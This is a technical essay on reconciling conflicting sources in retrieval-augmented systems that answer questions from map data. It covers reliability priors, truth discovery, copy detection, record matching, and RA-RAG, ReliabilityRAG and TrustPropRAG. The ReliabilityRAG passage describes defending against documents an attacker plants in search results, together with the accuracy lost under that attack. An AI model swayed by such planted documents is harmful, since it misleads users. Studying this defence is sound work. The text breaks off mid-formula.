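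Developers who prefer OpenStreetMap can connect a model to it through several open-source projects that Choudhary and colleagues list. The projects use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI models to outside tools and data. Google offers a similar connection to Google Maps for models from other companies.

A map search can leave out places that are on the map. A search tool described in Google's *MCP Tools Reference* returns at most five places unless the model asks for more, and never more than ten. A clinic missing from a list of five may have been the sixth result.

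## Giving sources different weights

When sources disagree about a clinic's closing time, a retrieval system can count them equally or give some more weight than others. Designers can fix the weights in advance by type of source, for example by trusting government pages more than forums. Software can also estimate each source's reliability by checking its claims or comparing them with those of other sources. Fixed weights are easy to set up and can be used from the first question, but they don't adjust for differences between districts.

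### Fixed weights by type of source

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested fixed weights on 120 health documents. They gave each type of source a reliability prior, a number for how far to trust such a source before looking at its claims:

| Type of source | Prior |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed | 0.95 |
| Government | 0.90 |
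| Established news | 0.75 |
| Organisation's report | 0.70 |
| Blog | 0.50 |
| User-generated | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
| AI-generated | 0.30 |

The system retrieved the 15 documents most similar to the question, multiplied each similarity score by the prior, and kept the best five:

score = similarity × prior

Ten of the documents contained misleading medical claims and were written to resemble the topics of the test questions. Across ten questions, the priors raised the share of relevant documents in the top five from 48% to 72%. Documents counted as relevant if they were on the right topic, so this is only indirect evidence about accuracy. The share of misleading documents fell only from 32% to 28%, and it rose on two questions.

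The priors are reasonable guesses, but nobody measured them, and the results depend on how far apart they are. On four of the questions, a narrower range of priors raised the share of relevant documents from 50% to 55%, while the range in the table raised it to 80%. The method also relies on honest labels, and the researchers point out that a misleading page passed off as a government page gets the government's prior.

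OpenStreetMap would presumably count as user-generated, with a prior of 0.40 against 0.90 for a government page. A government page could then outrank an OSM record with less than half the similarity (0.40 / 0.90 ≈ 0.44). For example, an OSM record of the right clinic with a similarity of 0.90 would score 0.36, while a general ministry page about clinics with a similarity of 0.41 would score 0.37. The prior would also be the same for a clinic's licence as for its closing time.

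### Estimating reliability from agreement

Software can estimate how reliable sources are without knowing any of the right answers. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for doing this when several doctors assess the same patients. Computer scientists later applied the idea to websites and databases and called it truth discovery.

Suppose three sources answer many yes-or-no questions, such as whether a clinic opens on Sundays. If they make their errors independently, and each is equally reliable whether the answer is yes or no, then sources with reliabilities p₁ and p₂ agree with probability

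a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

This can be rewritten as 2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1). Three sources form three pairs, which give three equations with three unknowns. The solution for the first source is

2p₁ − 1 = √[(2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)]

Suppose A and B agree on 74% of the questions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. For A, the right-hand side is √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, so A is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C. The agreement rates would be identical if A, B and C were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, so we have to assume the sources are mostly better than chance.

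With more sources, software guesses the answers, uses them to estimate each source's reliability, uses those estimates to improve the answers, and repeats. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) used a version of this method to combine nine small language models' answers to 1,560 test questions. The combined answers were right 76.9% of the time, and weights fitted using the correct answers were not significantly better. This is good evidence that agreement can replace an answer key when sources fail in different ways. However, the nine models were chosen for their variety, whereas websites about one village may all depend on the same record.

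### RA-RAG, step by step

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, applied the idea to retrieved documents. Their system, RA-RAG (short for Reliability-Aware RAG), estimates reliability before any user asks a question:

1. It keeps each source's documents separate. A source can be a website, a person or a social media account.
2. It turns claims in the documents into test questions. A claim that 5G networks cause COVID-19 becomes "What causes COVID-19?"
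3. A language model answers each question from one source at a time. A filter replaces answers that the documents don't support with "I don't know".
4. The system groups answers with the same meaning and takes a vote, in which every source starts with a weight of 1.
5. It estimates each source's reliability, w, as the share of its answers that match the winning ones, leaving out "I don't know".
6. It gives each of the N sources a new weight, v = Nw − 1, and repeats the process from step 4 until the weights settle.

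When a user asks a question, RA-RAG checks sources from most to least reliable, skips those with nothing relevant, and stops once it has four. It then chooses the answer whose supporting sources have the most total weight.

In one example, the question was when the eighth season of the television series *Shameless* began. Two of six sources gave November 2018, one gave November 2017, and three had no answer. A simple majority vote picks 2018, which is wrong. RA-RAG had estimated the reliability of the two sources that gave 2018 at 0.26 and 0.32, and of the one that gave 2017 at 0.89. The formula in step 6 gives the 2018 answer a total weight of 1.48 (0.56 + 0.92) and the 2017 answer a weight of 4.34, so RA-RAG picks 2017.

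Hwang and colleagues built the test sources themselves, mixing true and false documents in known proportions. They used 200 questions to estimate the sources' reliability and 1,400 to test the answers. With nine sources, some right 90% of the time and the others 10%, RA-RAG continued to perform well as the number of unreliable sources grew, while majority voting got much worse once there were more than four of them.

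Limiting the vote to four relevant sources saved a great deal of computing at a small cost in accuracy. These results are for GPT-4o-mini:

| Sources available | Accuracy using all | Accuracy using four | Text processed per question, all | Text processed per question, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59.7% | 59.7% | 3,138 tokens | 3,055 tokens |
| 10 | 74.4% | 72.7% | 6,272 tokens | 4,251 tokens |
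| 1,000 | 78.0% | 76.8% | 627,115 tokens | 5,415 tokens |

Checking sources for relevance was important. A very accurate register of public hospitals, for example, is no help with a question about a private clinic. With 1,000 sources, taking the four most reliable ones whether or not they covered the question scored only 68.9%.

The team also estimated the reliability of three real sources by checking their claims against Google News results:

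| Source | Claims | Estimated reliability | Reliability according to fact-checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 17.5% | 16.5% |
| Politician B | 104 | 53.9% | 60.6% |
| An X account that shares breaking news | 244 | 66.0% | 73.8% |

The estimates are close, but fact-checkers had already chosen to examine the politicians' claims, and the news search may have returned those fact-checks. The system judged individual claims correctly about 94% of the time for the politicians and 80% for the X account, whose recent posts had less coverage. Hwang and colleagues expect difficulties with specialised topics for the same reason. A rural clinic's closing time may appear in only two places online, which is too few for a useful vote.

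### How much should each vote count?

If sources make their errors independently, the best weight for a yes-or-no question is the logarithm of the odds that the source is right:

weight = ln[p / (1 − p)]

A source that is right half the time has a weight of zero, because its answer is no more informative than a coin toss. One that is usually wrong has a negative weight and counts as evidence for the opposite answer.

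Suppose a clinic is equally likely beforehand to be open or closed on Sundays. An official register with a reliability of 0.9 lists it as closed, while three independent volunteer sources, each with a reliability of 0.7, list it as open (these figures are invented). The register has a weight of ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.20. Each volunteer source has a weight of ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85, for a combined weight of 2.54. The evidence therefore slightly favors the volunteers' answer, with a 59% chance that the clinic is open.

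If all three volunteer sources copied one record, they provide only one source's worth of evidence. Their combined weight is then 0.85, which is less than the register's, and the register has a 79% probability of being right. The system has the same records in both cases, so the decision depends entirely on where the volunteer sources got their information.

RA-RAG's weights can give a different answer from log-odds because they rise in a straight line with reliability, whereas log-odds rise steeply as reliability approaches 100%. Suppose the register were right 99% of the time. With four sources, RA-RAG's formula gives the register a weight of 2.96 and the three independent volunteer sources a combined 5.40, so it chooses the volunteers' answer. Log-odds give the register 4.60 against 2.54, and the register would be right in about 89% of such disagreements. The straight-line rule does less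 harm when the 99% estimate is wrong, but it gives too little weight to a source that really is that reliable.

### When sources copy each other

Copying also distorts the estimates of reliability. Suppose the ministry's register is right 90% of the time, and two websites copy the same volunteer record, which is right 70% of the time. The register agrees with each website on 66% of questions, and the websites always agree with each other. The three-source formula above then gives the register a reliability of 66% and each website 100%. A system that weighted votes by these estimates would make the mistake about Sandy Island with even more confidence than one that only counted them.

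*Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) pointed out that methods for combining conflicting data typically assumed that sources were independent. In the same year, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava proposed in *Integrating Conflicting Data* that copying could be detected from shared errors. Two careful sources will agree on many true facts without copying each other, but they are unlikely to make the same unusual mistake.

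The table shows how strong this evidence is under the paper's starting values, where each source is wrong 20% of the time and a copier takes 80% of its data from the other source. The last column is the factor by which one observation multiplies the odds that one source copied from the other.

| Observation | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Effect on the odds of copying |
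|---|---|---|---|
| Same true value | 64% | 77% | × 1.2 |
| Same false value, out of 100 possible ones | 0.04% | 16% | × 400 |
| Same false value on a yes-or-no question | 4% | 17% | × 4.2 |
| Different values | 36% | 7% | × 0.2 |

Coordinates are therefore good for detecting copies. If two databases put a clinic at the same point in a lake, one almost certainly copied the other or both used the same source. A shared wrong answer about Sunday opening is much weaker evidence. So is a shared out-of-date closing time, because two people could have recorded it independently when it was still correct. Dong and her co-authors extended their model to allow for common errors like these.

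Software has to identify false values to spot shared errors, but it also has to identify which sources copied to find the false values. The 2009 method therefore alternates between these two tasks. It reduces the weight of a source that probably copied instead of removing it, since a copier may have checked some of the data or added its own. In the Sunday example, suppose there is a 40% chance of copying between any two of the volunteer sources. They then count as about 2.14 independent sources and have a combined weight of 1.81, which changes the decision in favor of the register, with its weight of 2.20.

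Dong and colleagues tested the method on 24,364 listings from 877 online bookshops, which often disagreed about who wrote a book. They checked the results against the covers of 100 books:

| Method | Author lists correct |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71% |
| Weighting by estimated accuracy | 79% |
| Discounting copies | 83% |
| Both | 87% |
| Both, with partial credit for similar lists | 89% |

Discounting copies helped more than weighting by accuracy. In a simulation where 80% of the sources were copiers, weighting by accuracy while ignoring copying did worse than a majority vote. The bookshops that others copied most were not especially dependable, and a vote among the ten most copied got only 58% right.

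Detecting copies from errors has limits. It requires sources that overlap on many facts, and *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that sources can also copy from a common origin or through a chain of other sources. If a record names its origin, as some coordinates in the Nairobi inventory do, a system can use that information directly. But many websites don't disclose where their data came from, so software has to infer it.

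Some newer methods check whether the retrieved text supports an answer. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) combines the answers from several runs of a search agent, giving more weight to a run if its answer closely matches the wording of a document it retrieved. This can catch answers that the model made up, but not copied errors, because an answer taken from any copy of the wrong record would match that copy.

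### Contradictions, planted documents and feedback

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) defends against documents that an attacker has planted among the search results. A language model answers the question from each document separately, and a second model looks for contradictions between the answers. The system keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents, since those are usually harder to fake. It then answers the question from the chosen set.

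On questions about current events, GPT-4o-mini answered correctly 77% of the time with ten ordinary documents, and 49% when an attacker controlled the top-ranked one. ReliabilityRAG raised accuracy under attack to 70% and lowered accuracy without an attack by only one point, to 76%. Its mathematical guarantee holds only if the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents and the second model rarely misses a contradiction.

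This defence keeps the largest set of sources that don't contradict each other, so it does little against errors that have spread by copying. If three travel sites repeat an old closing time and the ministry's page gives the new one, the system keeps the travel sites and discards the ministry's page, even if that page ranks first.

TrustPropRAG adds human feedback. In Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, software links documents that support each other, contradict each other or come from the same source, and gives each a trust score between 0 and 1. It chooses the scores to make the following penalties as small as possible:

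- For documents i and j that support each other or share a source, the penalty is (tᵢ − tⱼ)², so their scores should be similar.
- For documents that contradict each other, it is (tᵢ + tⱼ − 1)², so if one score is high the other should be low.
- For a document that users have rated, it is the squared difference between its score and the rating.

If users confirm one document, documents that contradict it lose trust, and documents that contradict those gain it. The effect weakens with each link.

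Without ratings, the software can't use these penalties to tell true documents from false ones. Replacing every score t with 1 − t leaves all the penalties between documents unchanged, so giving high scores to the false documents fits just as well as giving them to the true ones. The software starts by giving higher scores to documents with more support, which again favours the majority. Li and Chen's mathematical analysis therefore assumes that every connected group of documents contains at least one that somebody has rated, so it wouldn't cover a village whose records have no link to a rated document.

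In tests on three question sets, with 30% of the documents rated, 77% to 96% of the top five documents were factual, compared with 38% to 57% under ordinary retrieval. The share of questions answered correctly was 3 to 11 percentage points higher than with the best competing method. Most of the benefit came from rating the first 10% of documents. Even when 40% of the ratings were wrong, the system did better than it did with no ratings.

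The task was easier in the test than it would be in practice. Li and Chen generated the false documents, and for two of the three question sets they also invented the groupings by source, always putting true and false documents in different groups. One confirmed document was therefore good evidence for its whole group, but a real map has right and wrong entries side by side. When they removed these groupings in one experiment, the share of factual documents fell from 92% to 79%. The 79% is better evidence that the method works, since it is still well above the 62% they got by using the same ratings without spreading them.

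Feedback can also adjust a score for each source as a whole. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes a system that raises a source's score when it contributes to correct answers, lowers it after errors, and uses the score in ranking. Such a system learns fastest about places with the most users. In a village, the only resident who knows when the clinic closes may never ask a chatbot about it, so the system may get no feedback on a wrong answer.

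### What counts as one source

All of these methods depend on what the designer treats as a single source. A national map could be one source, or each district's part could be a separate source. Smaller units reflect local differences, but each has fewer facts from which to estimate reliability.

*Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015), a Google study, estimated the accuracy of 119 million web pages using 2.8 billion facts that software had extracted from the web. The researchers defined accuracy as the probability that a fact on the page is correct, so pages were not marked down for leaving facts out. They modelled the software's extraction mistakes separately from mistakes on the pages, because extraction mistakes were far more common. A map-based system also needs to separate the two, or it will underestimate OSM's accuracy whenever the language model misreads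 a record.

The estimates had almost no relation to PageRank, Google's measure of a page's importance based on links. The researchers inspected 100 websites with very high estimated accuracy and judged 85 trustworthy, but only 20 of those 85 had a high PageRank. Fourteen of 15 popular gossip sites were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. *Data Fusion* (2015) also states that trust based on links is not directly related to accuracy. A system that measures reliability by search rank, as ReliabilityRAG can, is therefore using a poor guide to accuracy, though one that may be hard to fake.

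About three quarters of the pages supplied fewer than five facts, too few to judge them individually. The software merged these pages with others on the same website that gave the same kind of fact, such as dates of birth. If the merged pages still had too few facts, it combined them with the rest of the site. The researchers call this borrowing "statistical strength" from related pages. Merging improved the estimates when the software started with no known answers, but made them slightly worse when it started with accuracies based on Freebase, a collaboratively written database. Merging is therefore most useful where nobody has checked the facts independently, as is usual in sparse regions.

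### Borrowing a reputation for a sparse region

A simple formula combines a source's wider record with a few local checks. Let R be its reliability overall, m the number of checks that this wider record should count as, and k the number of correct entries among n local checks:

estimated reliability = (mR + k) / (m + n)

Suppose OSM is right about 90% of clinics overall, and the designer counts this as 20 checks. Someone then checks five clinics in a remote district and finds three entries correct. The estimate is

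(20 × 0.9 + 3) / (20 + 5) = 21 / 25 = 84%

Three out of five is 60%, but a sample of five is compatible with almost any reliability between 15% and 95%. The two errors should count against the map, but they aren't enough to dismiss it. As local checks accumulate, they have more influence on the estimate. If 30 of 50 entries are correct, the estimate falls to 48 / 70, or about 69%.

The value of m should depend on how much the source varies from place to place. If it is nearly the same everywhere, m should be large, because the national record is strong evidence about the district. OSM varies a great deal, which is a reason to choose a smaller m. With m = 5, the same three correct checks out of five give 75%.

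The bigger danger is borrowing from the wrong places. The 84% estimate for the thinly checked district comes mostly from well-mapped areas, where many people notice and correct mistakes. Suppose that checks in other remote districts with few mappers found 65% of entries correct. Using that figure for R gives (13 + 3) / 25 = 64%. If the ministry's register is right 75% of the time in the district, OSM outweighs it on a yes-or-no question at 84% (1.66 against 1.10) but not at 64% (0.58 against 1.10). Designers should therefore group districts by how many people map them and how often, even if the districts are far apart, and borrow from the national average only when they have no data from similar districts.

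### Weights by place, kind of fact and date

A single weight for each source, like a single accuracy score, hides how the source's accuracy varies by kind of fact and by place, so a system should use separate weights for different kinds of fact and different places.

Age should also reduce the weight, at a rate that depends on the fact. If an entry was right with probability r when someone made it, and such facts change u times a year on average, the chance that it is still right after t years without an update is roughly

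r × e^(−ut)

Take an OSM record that is four years old and was 90% likely to be right when new. If clinics change their hours once in five years (u = 0.2), the closing time is now right with a probability of about 40%. If they move once in 50 years (u = 0.02), the location is right with a probability of about 83%. The system should still use this record to find the clinic, but it should look for newer evidence of when it closes. (The date has to be the date of the last check on that detail, which OSM seldom records.)

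A source that has a 40% probability (p) of being right still provides useful evidence when many answers are possible. With n equally likely wrong answers, its weight is ln[np / (1 − p)]. For a yes-or-no question, n is 1 and the weight is −0.41. With ten plausible wrong closing times, the weight is 1.90, because a random error is unlikely to produce six o'clock. Dong and her co-authors used this formula for both the bookshops and the web pages.

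### Objections

Giving each source a separate weight for each kind of fact in each district would take far more checks than anyone is likely to make. Ten sources, eight kinds of fact and 500 districts would need 40,000 weights, and 50 checks for each would come to two million. Even then, the margin of error on a reliability of 80% would be about 11 percentage points either way. This rules out estimating every weight from scratch. The number of checks is less of a problem if districts borrow estimates from similar places, because a few dozen checks can then improve the estimates for many districts at once. A designer could also begin with two or three groups of districts and split them only when the checks show a clear difference.

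Computation is a smaller obstacle when answering questions than when preparing the weights. RA-RAG selected four sources, which kept the cost of a question below a tenth of a US cent even with 1,000 sources available. TrustPropRAG took 10 to 18 minutes to link collections of roughly 800 to 1,000 documents, and the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of documents. Copy detection is even harder to scale. In 2015, Dong and colleagues could not yet apply it to billions of web sources. A map service could reduce the work by first matching records of the same place, then comparing only those records.

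Cross-checking also favors errors that most sources share. If the majority has the old closing time, a source with the new one looks unreliable, gets less weight, and is less able to correct the majority on the next question. This is most likely just after a fact changes, when the best-maintained source is often the only one that is right. Independent checks help, unlike more voting. In the Google study, starting from accuracies based on Freebase roughly halved the average squared error of the estimates, from 0.105 to 0.054, though Freebase also supplied many of the test answers, which may make the improvement look larger than it is. For a map, phoning even a small random sample of clinics would give the system something to rely on besides agreement between sources.

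Weighting can also be unfair to poor regions, where the volunteer map may be the only source. A low weight does no harm in a vote about one clinic if no other source covers it, but in a ranking of search results it can remove the clinic altogether. With the priors in the health experiment, an OSM record of a village clinic with a similarity of 0.8 would score 0.32, while a government page about a hospital in the district capital with a similarity of 0.5 would score 0.45. A patient might then hear only about the hospital, even though the clinic is nearby.

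The effect could also reinforce itself. When Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon let their system adjust its priors after each question, government pages gained the most, while types of source that never reached the top five, including user-generated documents, kept their low starting values. A village's map entries could stay at low values in the same way, with no users to confirm or correct them. Ranking places by relevance first would be safer, with reliability used only to choose between conflicting records of the same place and to set the answer's level of confidence.

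## Reconciling records that disagree

Weighting sources can settle a disagreement only if the records describe the same thing. If the ministry's list and OSM give different closing times because there are two clinics, both times may be right, and a vote between them would discard a correct record. A system therefore has to determine whether two records describe the same clinic and, if they do, why they differ.

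### Five causes of disagreement

*A consolidated and geolocated facility list in Senegal from triangulating secondary data* merged 12,965 entries from 16 datasets into 4,685 facilities. It contains examples of most of the reasons why records disagree:

| Cause | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Different dates | An older list has a health hut that the authorities later upgraded to a health post | Take the newer record |
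| Different definitions | One list gives a clinic's department, another its health district | State the definition |
| Different objects | Two health posts in the Ziguinchor region are both called Mlomp | Keep both |
| Plain error | Surveys recorded many health centres as hospitals | Correct it |
| Contested fact | None in Senegal's lists, but sovereignty over the Falkland Islands is one | Report the dispute |

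Misdiagnosing why records disagree can introduce errors. Senegal has 45 departments and nearly 80 health districts, and both count as the level below the region. A system that treated the difference between these counts as an error would change a value that was already right.

The newer record can also be the wrong one. The facility at Ninefecha was a hospital until 2013 and reopened as a health post in 2014. A series of national surveys classified it as a hospital from 2014 to 2016, as a health post in 2017, and as a hospital again in 2018. A system that always used the latest survey would have replaced the correct 2017 classification with an incorrect one in 2018.

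### Can language models recognise the cause?

*DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) collected 458 questions with about nine Google results each. Experts sorted the questions into five types: no conflict, complementary information, conflicting opinions, outdated information and misinformation. Complementary answers can all be right because they use different definitions or describe different objects. For example, search results date Toyota's beginnings to 1933, 1937 or 1955 because they refer to different divisions of the company or to its first cars.

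Each type of conflict has a fitting response, similar to those in the table. Six model configurations gave the fitting response 59% to 68% of the time with an ordinary prompt, and about 24 points more often when given the correct type. They mainly improved at handling the conflict, since the share of answers containing the correct fact hardly changed. Conflicting opinions were the hardest type. Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode handled 36.2% of these properly without help and 87.9% when given the type. Without help, it often presented only one side. When sources agreed or some were out of date, it tended to hedge unnecessarily.

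In practice, the model has to identify the type of conflict itself, and the best model in the study did so correctly for 65.3% of the questions. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, tested newer models on 406 of the same questions, and Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 70.0%. They also tested 11 "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of options instead of writing text. These scored 50% to 67% and cost at most US$0.41 per thousand questions, compared with US$3.65 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a search service could afford to run one on every question.

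The benefit of a predicted type is less clear. According to one AI judge, the share of fitting responses rose from 87.9% to 91.6% when the model received a predicted type, and to 95.3% when it received the true type. A second judge's ratings improved only with the true type.

The most relevant result for map data is that removing every publication date from the search results made no measurable difference to accuracy, and neither did adding a ranking by age. Khatri and colleagues think the models recognise old pages from their content, such as the words "former" or "as of". A map record has no such wording, so opening hours of "08:00–18:00" look the same after one year as after ten. It is probably safer for software to compare the dates and apply the rule than to leave this to the model.

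The models also struggled to spot an error in a single source. For 96 questions where the sources had agreed, the researchers changed one source to give a plausible wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52.1% of these cases as misinformation. The original benchmark has only five natural examples of misinformation, too few to measure how well models recognise it in ordinary search results.

### How software matches records

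Conflation means matching records from different datasets that describe the same thing and merging them. It usually has four steps:

1. Find candidate pairs. Two lists of 5,000 clinics form 25 million possible pairs, so software normally considers only records that are close together or have similar names.
2. Compare each pair's names, types, shapes and positions.
3. Decide whether the pair matches.
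4. Merge the matched records, one attribute at a time.

Relying on distance in the first step can miss matching records. *Omni Geometry Representation Learning vs Large Language Models for Geospatial Entity Resolution* (Wijegunarathna, Stock and Jones, 2025) matched places in OSM, the GeoNames database and New Zealand's official gazetteer. Two sources' points for Aoraki/Mount Cook National Park are more than 7 kilometres apart, although their outlines of the park almost coincide. Software that searched only within a kilometre would never compare the two records.

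Matching records by name is also unreliable. One wharf appears as Queens Wharf in one source and Te Wāpū o Queen in another. Makara cemetery and the road beside it share a name and overlap on the map, so only the type of feature distinguishes them. Methods therefore combine several clues. The review *Digital gazetteers* (2025) covers approaches that range from requiring identical names to a classifier that also compares elevation and land cover.

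The team in Senegal first matched facilities by name because many had no coordinates. Software removed words for the type of facility, expanded abbreviations such as "St." and compared the remaining names within each region. It used the Jaro–Winkler distance, which is 0 for identical names and 1 for names with nothing in common. A misspelling such as "Nematabba" for "Nemataba" gives about 0.02, well within the team's limit of 0.2. People then checked the matches and rechecked any whose coordinates were more than a kilometre apart.

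Language models can also decide whether two records match. Wijegunarathna and colleagues tested this in five regions of New Zealand using the F1 score, which combines the share of proposed matches that are right with the share of true matches found. The small model Llama-3-8B scored 59% to 76% with a simple prompt and 81% to 95% after training on labelled pairs. Their purpose-built model, which uses the shapes of places, scored 85% to 99%.

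A newer model did well without such training, though on a different kind of record. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) reports an F1 score of 94.95% for GPT-5 Nano in matching entries from sources such as sanctions lists. The prompt told the model to look for contradictions and not to treat a missing field as a difference, which is right for maps too, since many of their fields are empty. But the prompt said to call two records the same unless they conflicted. That rule is risky where map data is sparse, because it would merge two village clinics recorded only as "clinic".

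In the last step, the Senegal team preferred coordinates from government-linked sources and used the most recent facility type. Its lists disagreed about who owned or managed 40.4% of the facilities. The team kept every source's value in a second file so users could choose between them or undo a decision.

### Sidewalks and roads in Bellevue

Lines are harder to match than points, since two sources may split the same street in different places. In *Can Large Language Models Integrate Spatial Data?*, Han, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) tested five language models on two such tasks with data from Bellevue, Washington. The first task, with 1,000 test pairs, was to decide whether a sidewalk ran alongside a road. The second, with 399 pairs, was to decide whether lines from OSM and another dataset at least partly showed the same sidewalk.

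| Method | Sidewalk beside road | Same sidewalk |
|---|---|---|
| Raw coordinates, average of the five models | 54–58% | about 60% |
| With computed measurements, best model | 98.4% | 96.0% |
| With measurements and a review step, best model | 99.5% | 96.5% |
| Hand-made rules, best version | 99.0% | 96.2% |
| Hand-made rules, worst version | 65.4% | 84.2% |

Given raw coordinates, the models usually named sensible criteria, such as distance and direction, but then miscalculated them or asserted a result without calculating anything. Software removed that difficulty by calculating the smallest angle between the lines, the shortest distance between them, and their overlap after widening each line by 10 metres. With these measurements, only the larger models did consistently well.

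In the review step, a model received a first answer, wrote a critique of it and answered again. This greatly improved poor first answers when the model had the measurements, but often made answers worse when it didn't.

The models' best results beat the best rules by five pairs out of 1,000 on one task and by a single pair on the other, which is no real difference. The models' advantage is that nobody had to choose thresholds, and a poor choice can make the results much worse, as the last row shows. A good rule that someone has already tuned is cheaper to run and easier to check.

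The five models date from 2024. Newer models do well at map questions when tools handle the geometry, as GPT-6 Luna did in West Lafayette. Training can also help models work with coordinates directly. *From Fragments to Global Maps* (2026) trained a language model to merge overlapping fragments of driving maps, and the model outperformed hand-made rules and optimisation methods on two datasets. The result is weaker evidence about merging OSM with an official map, because the fragments did not come from rival sources with different dates and definitions.

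### How Overture merges buildings

Overture Maps applies conflation to the whole world. The Overture Maps Foundation offers nearly 4.2 billion features, including buildings, roads, addresses and businesses. According to Overture Maps Foundation's *Buildings Guide*, OSM has the highest priority for buildings. Other sources fill in what OSM lacks:

- Esri Community Maps, another source of community-contributed data
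- official data from Spain's national mapping agency and the city of Vancouver
- outlines that software traced from images, from Microsoft, Google and a dataset for East Asia

This favors crowdsourced data over the official source. The foundation wants local knowledge and manual edits to take precedence, and anyone can fix a building in OSM and expect to see the change in Overture's next monthly release. But OSM gets the same priority everywhere, no matter how carefully someone drew the outline.

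Overture treats two outlines as the same building if their intersection over union (IoU) is above 0.5:

IoU = area where the outlines overlap / total area they cover together

If two identical outlines of a house are squares with 10-metre sides, and one is shifted sideways by d metres, their shared area divided by their combined area is (10 − d) / (10 + d). A shift of 3 metres gives 0.54, which is a match, but 4 metres gives 0.43, which is not. The outlines of a warehouse 60 metres wide could be shifted by nearly 20 metres and still match. If the house outlines are shifted by 12 metres, they don't overlap at all, and under Overture's rules the map can include both. Misaligned images can therefore create duplicates of small houses while large buildings merge correctly.

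When building outlines from two sources match, Overture can add a height from one source to the shape from the other. It gives the building a stable identifier, which is meant to apply to that building in every source. "Bridge files" link these identifiers to the sources' own records, but only for one-to-one matches, so they can't cover a terrace of houses that the sources divide into different numbers of buildings.

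Records of businesses and other places are harder to reconcile because places open, close and move. *Places Deep Dive* (Popovic, Piper and Weckmüller, 2026), a presentation to Overture's members, describes a dataset of more than 70 million places from Meta, Microsoft, Foursquare and others. Each place has a confidence score for whether it exists, but the score doesn't measure whether its opening hours are right. The team wants to use the overlap between sources to refine the scores, though copied records would inflate the scores.

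The presentation reports that in a batch of about 350,000 US shops and restaurants due in May 2026, roughly 57% were open, 31% were closed and 12% were junk. The map also showed 348 Indian car manufacturers in Africa. Most seriously, third-party data often overwrote updates that business owners had verified. Popovic and colleagues want owners' data to come with timestamps so that Overture can tell it apart from inferred data. Until then, a system should not assume that a merged record contains the best value from its sources.

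### One clinic or two?

Suppose a ministry's list has a Riverside Health Post and OSM has a St Anne's Clinic 400 metres away. The distance alone doesn't show whether these are one facility or two. Among the Senegalese facilities with several different coordinates, 26.8% had points more than 2 kilometres apart, even after people had checked the matches.

The system can ask how much more often each clue occurs when two records describe the same clinic than when they describe different ones. The ratios multiply the odds of a match:

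odds after the clues = odds before × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × …

(Taking logarithms turns this into a sum, as with the log-odds weights for sources.) The figures below are invented, and the calculation treats the clues as independent:

| Clue | Share of same-clinic pairs | Share of different-clinic pairs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 to 500 metres apart | 15% | 10% | 1.5 |
| Names have nothing in common | 10% | 90% | 0.11 |
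| Same phone number | 60% | 1% | 60 |

If half of all nearby pairs of records in similar districts describe the same clinic, the odds of a match start at 1 to 1. The distance and the names reduce them to about 1 to 6, a 14% chance. A shared phone number raises them to 10 to 1, or 91%. If either record lacks a phone number, the system should leave the phone number row out of the calculation, because a missing number is not evidence that the clinics are different.

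Suppose the numbers do match, and the system accepts that there is one clinic. It still has to find out why each attribute differs:

| Attribute | Ministry | OSM | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Riverside Health Post | St Anne's Clinic | Official and everyday names | Keep both names |
| Location | Centre of the village | A building that a mapper visited | The ministry's point is approximate | Use OSM's location |
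| Type | Health post | Clinic | Different definitions | Give the ministry's category and say whose it is |
| Closing time | Five o'clock, confirmed this year | Six o'clock, four years old | Different dates | Use five o'clock, unless newer evidence contradicts it |

The merged record takes its location from one source and its closing time from the other, so it needs a separate provenance for each.

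Without a phone number, a 14% chance of a match is too low to merge the records but too high to ignore. A wrong merge deletes a real clinic and may attach its hours to another building, while a wrong split adds a clinic that doesn't exist but is usually easier to fix, because both original records survive. The merged list for Senegal keeps uncertain cases separate and flags them, with 347 facilities still awaiting review. Sometimes a phone call can resolve a case. For *Geographical access to care at birth in Ghana*, researchers combined several national lists, then phoned district health offices about the locations they couldn't resolve.

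Meanwhile, the system can answer any question that has the same answer in both cases. If the records are otherwise reliable, the village has at least one clinic, whether they describe one or two. The system should abstain only from saying how many clinics there are or which closing time applies to which building.

### Choosing between records, memory and abstention

A language model may also remember something that contradicts the retrieved records. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *After Retrieval, Before Generation*, distinguish four situations: both the memory and the retrieved text are right, only the memory is right, only the text is right, or neither is. In the last case the model should decline to answer. Their system, BRIDGE, chooses between these responses as follows:

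1. A model estimates how much the question depends on retrieval (r) and on memory (g), where r + g = 1. A question about a new phone should get a high r.
2. BRIDGE breaks the question into smaller ones and divides them between search and the model's memory in proportion to r and g.
3. It scores how well the resulting texts agree. If memory and retrieved text agree with each other, it uses both.
4. Otherwise it calculates a trust score for each:

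T(retrieved) = r × [A + (1 − B)]

T(memory) = g × [B + (1 − A)]

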